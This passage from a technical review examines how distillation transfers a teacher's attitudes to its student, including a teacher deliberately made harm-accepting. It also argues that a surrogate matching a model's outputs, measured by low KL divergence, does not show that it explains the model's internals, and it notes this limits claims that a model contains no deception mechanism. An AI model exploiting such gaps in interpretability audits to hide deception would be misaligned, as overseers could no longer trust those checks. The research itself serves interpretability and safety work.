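| Qwen2.5-7B, where teachers differed | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B, none | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B, random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B, where teachers differed | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 points |

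Leaving out the tokens on which the teachers differed reduced the gap but didn't remove it, so the signal must also be in text where both teachers would have picked the same token, or at positions this method doesn't mark. Having a different model paraphrase the answers didn't remove the gap either.

The effect did not depend on using the teacher's text. In another experiment, two students wrote their own responses and learned only from the teacher's probabilities, using reverse KL. The Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm in 35.8% of scenarios with the harm-avoiding teacher and 28.4% with the harm-accepting one. This gap was smaller than with finetuning, but statistically significant.

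Imprinting was weaker with Mistral teachers, and the choice of teacher had no consistent effect on how often students complied with harmful requests in two other safety tests. Later training on preferred and rejected responses made the students of the harm-accepting teacher more cautious, but still less cautious than students of the unmodified Qwen teacher given the same training. Tang and Yen gave their teachers these attitudes deliberately, so the results don't show how large such shifts are in ordinary distillation.

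These students moved towards their teachers on questions outside the training set. There is less evidence that distillation loses a teacher's good behaviour. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that truthfulness and ethical judgement can get worse even when the student predicts text about as well as its teacher. But its experiments only compare distilled students before and after a repair. They don't score the teachers, so they don't measure whether distillation caused a loss.

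The repair improved scores for truthfulness and ethical judgement by 1.6% to 8.6%, while perplexity never worsened by more than 1.6%, so these behaviours can change with little effect on text prediction. To find out whether distillation had damaged them, one would have to give the same questions to the teacher, the student and a model of the student's size trained without the teacher.

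## Whether a surrogate with matching outputs explains the original

A developer who only wants correct answers may not care how a student produces them, but researchers who fit a surrogate to explain a model want to know how the original reaches its answers. Many of them use KL or a similar score as evidence that the surrogate is right. A large divergence shows that an explanation is wrong or incomplete, but a small one is much weaker evidence that it is right, since two models can produce the same outputs by different computations.

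### Circuits, replacement models and simple surrogates

A circuit is a small set of a network's own components that produces a particular behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, searches for circuits in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers (blocks that process each token separately), linked by about 32,000 connections. In one task, John and Mary go to a store, Mary gives a drink to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "John". To test a circuit, Khadka runs the model on this sentence but overwrites every connection outside the circuit with its value from a second sentence, in which a changed name leads to a different answer. If the circuit is right, the next-token distribution should barely change. The score is

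$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}}$$

where KL compares the full model with the circuit, and KL_cut is the divergence after overwriting every connection. A perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. A score of 0.95 could mean that 0.05 nats remain or that 0.5 do, depending on whether KL_cut is 1 nat or 10.

A replacement model keeps most of the original network but swaps some parts for more interpretable ones. An MLP layer is usually replaced with a transcoder, which computes the layer's output from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, each layer's output can also depend on features from earlier layers. Researchers run the replacement model on ordinary inputs and measure the KL divergence of its output distribution from the original's, or how often the two models have the same top prediction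 (top-1 agreement).

Other surrogates are separate models that are simple enough to read. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) starts with hundreds of simple models, such as logistic regressions, that each imitate a complex classifier near one input, then selects a few that together cover most inputs. Seppäläinen and colleagues measure how closely the simple models match the classifier with squared Hellinger distance, which they consider more numerically stable than KL. On several datasets, five simple models imitated the classifier about as well as all 500.

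### The case for matching outputs

If a circuit fully explains a behaviour, the circuit alone should be able to produce it. A high KL divergence between the full model's outputs and the circuit's therefore counts against the explanation, even if other evidence supports it. KL is also a stricter test than accuracy, because it compares the two sets of outputs on every input, including those that both the model and the circuit get wrong.

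Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, show how much accuracy can hide. Their image classifier divides a picture into patches, with one token for each, and adds a summary token from which it predicts the class. They replaced MLP layers with transcoders for one type of token at a time and compared predictions on CIFAR-100:

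| Replaced layers | Change in accuracy | Flips | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch tokens, last 2 layers | −0.13 points | 2.5% | 0.002 |
| Patch tokens, last 5 layers | +0.05 points | 15.0% | 0.079 |
| Patch tokens, all 12 layers | −11.1 points | 35.2% | 0.412 |
| Summary token, last layer | −0.04 points | 5.4% | 0.010 |
| Summary token, all 12 layers | +0.07 points | 10.4% | 0.034 |

Replacing all the layers for the summary token flips one prediction in ten but leaves accuracy almost unchanged, because the flips that correct mistakes roughly cancel those that introduce them. Anyone using the replacement model to explain a particular prediction should first check that the original model makes the same prediction.

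A low KL is also easier to reach when more of the original model still runs. Transcoders replace only the MLP layers, so the original attention layers still move information between tokens. The patch tokens' output from the last layer never reaches the classifier, so the KL of 0.002 reflects one replaced layer rather than two. With all 12 layers replaced, errors from early layers pass through the later ones and accumulate.

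Chatzoudis and colleagues also used KL to check which layers contribute most to the final layer's output. On ImageNet-100, removing the highest-ranked layer's contribution raised KL from 0.007 to 0.232, while keeping only the top four layers' contributions raised it to 0.011. This supports their claim that a few layers account for most of the final layer's output. The result on CIFAR-100 is less clear, because keeping only the top four (0.071) changed the outputs nearly as much as removing the top one (0.080).

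For some purposes, a surrogate only has to match the original's outputs. A bank might want a short rule that predicts which loans its model will reject. The rule doesn't need to resemble the model's internal computation, so low divergence on realistic loan applications is the right test. The dispute is about stronger claims, such as the claim that a model uses a certain feature or contains no mechanism for deception.

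### Same outputs, different methods

Suppose one program adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, and another calculates *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Their outputs are identical, but a description of how the second works would be false of the first. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this problem in neural networks the proxy fidelity problem. If researchers find no deception circuit in a surrogate, they can't conclude that the original has none, because the original may compute the same outputs in another way.

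The problem is less severe for circuits, since a circuit consists of the original's own parts, but a low KL still doesn't single out one circuit. Khadka trained a program to find circuits automatically. For a task about choosing the right pronoun, it found a circuit with 628 connections that scored 0.997 and, after a little more training, one with 390 connections that scored 0.995. The larger circuit evidently contains connections that the behaviour doesn't need, which can't be inferred from its slightly higher score.

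Khadka therefore also checked whether removing the circuit from the full model destroyed the behaviour, whether a random set of connections of the same size failed to produce it, and whether the circuit included the components earlier researchers had identified. On seven tasks outside the program's training set, removing the circuits destroyed the behaviour and random sets failed to produce it. For the six tasks with known components, the circuits included 42 of the 44.

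### What exactly equal outputs guarantee

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied what output probabilities reveal about a model's final internal representation. They considered models that turn each input *x* into a vector *h*(*x*) of *M* numbers and have an output vector *u*(*y*) for each possible output *y*. The probabilities are

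$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{h(x)\cdot u(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{h(x)\cdot u(y')}}$$

Language models and most neural classifiers have a last step of this form. Choose any output *y*₀ as a reference. The denominator cancels when we compare two outputs, so

$$\ln \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = h(x)\cdot\big(u(y)-u(y_0)\big)$$

If a second model, with vectors *h*′ and *u*′, gives exactly the same probabilities, it has the same value on the left for every input and output. Take *M* outputs and make the differences *u*(*y*) − *u*(*y*₀) the columns of a matrix *U*, and do the same for the second model to get *U*′. Then *U*ᵀ*h*(*x*) = *U*′ᵀ*h*′(*x*), and therefore

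$$h(x) = (U^{\top})^{-1}\,U'^{\top}\,h'(x)$$

A single matrix converts the second model's representation of every input into the first's if a diversity condition holds. The differences between output vectors must point in *M* independent directions, so that *U* has an inverse, and the differences between representations must span all *M* dimensions, so that the conversion is reversible. Large language models should meet this condition easily, since they have many more tokens (about 50,000 in GPT-2) than dimensions.

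When outputs are exactly equal, the two models' final representations contain the same information in different coordinates. If a researcher finds a direction in one that tracks whether a sentence is in the past tense, the other has a corresponding direction. The result does not cover earlier layers, where the two models could still differ.

### How KL can vanish while representations stay unrelated

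The guarantee fails if the outputs differ even slightly. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily small while no linear map comes close to converting one model's representation into the other's.

Their main construction starts with a model whose output vectors all have the same length, ρ, and point in different directions. Each input's representation points closest to the vector of its top answer. To make the second model, they permute the output vectors among the answers, then turn each input's representation so that it makes the same angle with its top answer's new vector as it did with the old one.

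Suppose a classifier has four classes, and its two-dimensional output vectors point east for cat, north for dog, west for car and south for truck. Each image's representation has length 1 and points the same way as its class's vector. A second model swaps dog and car, so car points north and dog points west. In the first model, cat and car images have opposite representations, and any linear map would keep them opposite. In the second, they are at right angles, so no linear map can convert the first model's representations into the second's.

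Both models give a cat image the same probability of being a cat and the same small probability of being a truck. They differ only in the small probabilities they give to dog and car. Raising ρ from 3 to 12 brings both models' probability for the right class close to 1 and lowers the KL from 0.129 to 0.00007, but it doesn't change the images' representations.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated a similar pair with several lengths. They measured how well a linear map could relate the two representations by the average canonical correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no linear relation:

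| Length of output vectors | KL | Average correlation | Log-likelihood variance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.318 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 | 1.317 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 | 1.318 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.317 |

KL weights each log-ratio by the output's probability, so an image's relations to the wrong classes contribute less to the total as the model becomes more certain. Hinton and colleagues recovered this kind of information by distilling at a high temperature. In the four-class example at ρ = 12, dividing both models' logits by 12 raises the KL from 0.00007 to 0.124.

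### A distance that does guarantee similar representations

The last column of the table shows the distance that Nielsen and colleagues propose instead. For each output, it compares how the two models' log-probabilities vary from one input to another. With *p* for the first model and *q* for the second, the main term is

$$\mathrm{sd}_x\!\left[\frac{\ln p(y \mid x)}{\psi_p(y)} - \frac{\ln q(y \mid x)}{\psi_q(y)}\right], \qquad \psi_p(y) = \mathrm{sd}_x\!\left[\ln \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

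where sd is the standard deviation over inputs. The distance is the largest such value over the outputs, together with matching terms for the reference output and terms that exchange the roles of inputs and outputs. It also includes two terms, to which Nielsen and colleagues gave a tiny weight, that compare the scales ψ themselves.

This distance weights every output equally, however improbable. Lengthening the output vectors increases the log-probabilities and ψ by about the same factor, so the distance stays near 1.32 while KL falls.

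Nielsen and colleagues prove that if the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two representations is at most 2*M*ε, where *M* is the number of dimensions. Their dissimilarity measure is zero for representations that match after a rotation and a rescaling of each dimension, and near 1 for unrelated ones. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2*M*), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but 0.0005 for a thousand. A developer would therefore have to match the log-probabilities of even very unlikely tokens extremely closely to get any guarantee for a language model.

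The theorem shows that a low KL does not rule out a student whose representations differ from its teacher's, but it does not show that such students are common. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations and found swapped neighbours. Trucks were between cars and ships in one model, and between cars and horses in the other. But the KL between these models was 1.13 nats, so they are not an example of models with close outputs and different representations. In tests on artificial data, wider networks tended to learn more similar representations, which suggests that the worst case may become less common as networks grow.

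### Agreement on answers and on evidence

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that give similar answers also rely on the same evidence. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of a closed model, so they often study an open one and hope the findings apply to the closed one. The researchers tested eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that each come with a passage.

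For each question, they recorded a model's log-odds, the log of the ratio between its probabilities for the two answers. They then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. Agreement between two models is *r*², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line function of the other's can explain. The table gives the median over pairs of models:

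| Questions | Agreement on answers | Agreement on which sentences mattered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| True, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| False, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Across all statements, the models' log-odds match much more closely than the changes in their log-odds after a sentence is removed. Most of this gap disappears when we look at true and false statements separately. Good models give high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones, and the distance between the two groups produces a high *r*² even if the models' log-odds are only loosely related within each group. Subtracting the log-odds before and after removing a sentence cancels that distance, so the changes don't form two separate groups.

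On questions that both models answer correctly, the gap reverses. Keeping only these questions also narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower a correlation, so the reversal doesn't show that the models agree more on evidence than on answers. Chlenski and colleagues present the reversal only as a diagnostic.

The sentence agreement of 0.451 is therefore more informative than the gap. Repeated measurements agreed at 0.913 or higher, so noise can't explain most of the shortfall. Shuffled measurements gave 0.175, so the models share part of what they rely on. Agreement fell to 0.168 when the team removed single words instead of sentences.

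None of the models in the experiment was trained to match another, and a surrogate trained on the target's probabilities might do better. A high *r*² also doesn't mean that two models give the same probabilities, because it ignores differences in scale. If one model's log-odds were always twice another's, their *r*² would be 1.

An imperfect surrogate can still be useful if its users know when to trust it. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% for chance. On the other questions, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify the questions on which its guesses were reliable.

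Similar internals can also be misleading. The open models' average attention patterns agreed closely (median *r*² of 0.904), but the attention one model gave to a sentence predicted almost nothing about how much removing that sentence would affect another model (*r*² of 0.002).

### Pruned neurons and transcoders

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a case where two surrogates of the same model rank in opposite orders on two measures of fidelity. At least one of those measures must therefore be a poor guide to which surrogate explains the model better. The paper compares transcoders with a simpler way to make an MLP layer interpretable, which is to keep only its most active neurons for each token.

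At first the pruned neurons did badly on both KL and reconstructing the layer's output. Their squared reconstruction error was greater than the output's variance, so always predicting the average would have been better. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear map to correct the pruned layer's output. This lowered the KL below that of the transcoders, but the reconstruction error was still much higher than theirs.

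They conclude that transcoders capture some structure that improves reconstruction but doesn't affect the model's behaviour. That is plausible, because a layer's output can vary in directions that later layers barely use. But they trained the linear map partly on KL, which may have given the neurons an advantage on that metric. Nielsen and colleagues' theorem also shows why a lower KL can't establish that the neurons are the better explanation.

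Shabalin and Piotrowski's other tests give more direct evidence about which transcoder features correspond to something in the original. Some features closely match a single neuron, both in the inputs that activate them and in what they add to the output. In the later layers of many models, these account for about half of all feature activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski also retrained transcoders from different random starting points to see which features would reappear. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 94% of the neuron-like features reappeared, compared with about 9% of the others. A feature that appears in only one of two runs depends partly on chance, so it is weak evidence of a mechanism in the original.

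They also compared how the original layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. The neuron-like features matched the original's response well, while the others matched it poorly.

Transcoders still have advantages for interpreting a model. When the researchers looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. A more interpretable set of features may therefore be less faithful, and KL measures only part of that faithfulness.

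### Surrogates outside their training distribution

People often want an explanation so they can predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and a score on familiar inputs may not help with this. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) tested small transformers that had learned to close brackets in the right order. The training sequences had 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting.

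The team simplified the second attention layer by keeping only a few dimensions of the vectors that determine where it attends. They measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original and simplified models' attention patterns, and how often the two models predicted the same bracket. With only four dimensions, the predictions matched almost 100% of the time on bracket arrangements from training. On new arrangements, the original model was still almost always right but the simplified one often differed from it, so anyone relying on the simplified model would have underestimated the original's accuracy there.

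Another simplification, which made the layer attend only to the highest-scoring position, caused the opposite error. The simplified model matched the original well except on sequences with deeper nesting than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model was right slightly more often. The direction of the error is therefore hard to know in advance. The group found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages.

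Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, gives an example with numerical predictions. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The measure of fidelity was *R*², one minus the surrogate's squared error divided by the variance of the network's predictions. (Squared error is closely related to KL, because the KL between two bell curves of equal width is proportional to the squared distance between their centres.)

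| Model | *R*² on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate's fidelity to the network was 0.92, but it predicted actual costs less well than a linear model fitted without the network. It missed the small part of the network's behaviour that made it better than a linear model. The surrogate is therefore a reasonable description of most of the network's predictions but a poor explanation of why the network is accurate.

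Fidelity also changed with the inputs. On California house prices, a linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 for middle-income and high-income districts, but only 0.29 for the poorest tenth. Despite similar fidelity in the middle-income and high-income districts, the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle-income districts and more accurately in the high-income ones.

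### Matching under interventions

A stronger test changes something inside both models and checks whether their outputs change in the same way. Barez and colleagues recommend interchange intervention, which Geiger and collaborators developed to compare a network with a simpler description of its computation.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed explanation is that it first adds the first two and then adds the third. A researcher believes that a certain group of neurons stores the first sum. The test has four steps:

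1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 9, and save the activations of those neurons. According to the explanation, they represent 9.
2. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activations of those neurons with the saved ones.
3. Make the same replacement in the explanation, which then adds 9 and 3 to get 12.
4. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

If the neurons actually store the sum of the last two numbers, the saved value is 14 and the network outputs 15. Both ways of adding give the same answers on ordinary inputs, so no divergence between outputs could have revealed the mistake.

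The same idea works for surrogates that output probabilities. Write *x* for the ordinary input, *x*′ for the input that supplies the saved activation, and *c* for the component that the researcher replaces. The loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,x',\,c}\Big[D_f\big(p_{c \leftarrow x'}(\cdot \mid x)\,\parallel\, q_{c \leftarrow x'}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Researchers can use this average to test a finished surrogate or to train a more faithful one. They still have to choose a divergence, but they compare the models in many more situations.

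In the four-class example, the two models with output vectors of length 12 had a KL of 0.00007 on ordinary images. Replacing the first number in a dog image's representation with the one from a cat image, in both models, raises the KL to 11.3 nats. The first model then divides its probability equally between cat and dog, while the second is almost certain of cat.

That comparison assumes that the first number has the same role in both models. In general, a researcher has to propose which parts correspond, and a failed test may only mean that the proposal was wrong. A researcher who tries many proposals could also find one that passes by chance, and should then test it again with new inputs and new replacements.

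Thorough testing takes many runs because there are so many possible interventions. In Chlenski and colleagues' study, removing each sentence once took 27,516 extra runs per model, or about eight for each question. Removing each word once would have taken 476,154, so they tested a sample of 10,000. There are even more possible interventions inside a network. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections separately on 20 pairs of sentences, as many as Khadka used for each behaviour, would take 640,000 runs. Some components matter only in combination, and testing every pair of connections would take about 10 billion runs.

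Researchers can save time by estimating which components matter and testing only those. Khadka ranked the connections with a faster method and searched among the top 3,000. Even when all 3,000 were included, faithfulness on some tasks was only 0.85, so the ranking had left out connections that affected the outputs. Barez and colleagues recommend testing several other properties, such as whether an explanation stays the same across random seeds, but warn that the full set of tests may be too demanding for large studies.

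Interventions can also put a model in a state it would never reach in normal use. Deleting a sentence may make a passage incoherent, and activations from two inputs may never occur together. A mismatch in such a state could be irrelevant to how the model normally works.

Swapping activations requires access to the internals of both models, which users of closed models don't have. They can still change the input and measure the effect if the developer reveals some output probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because their developers reveal none. Removing sentences from the input can support a claim about which evidence a closed model relied on, but it can't confirm that a circuit found in an open model also exists in the closed one.
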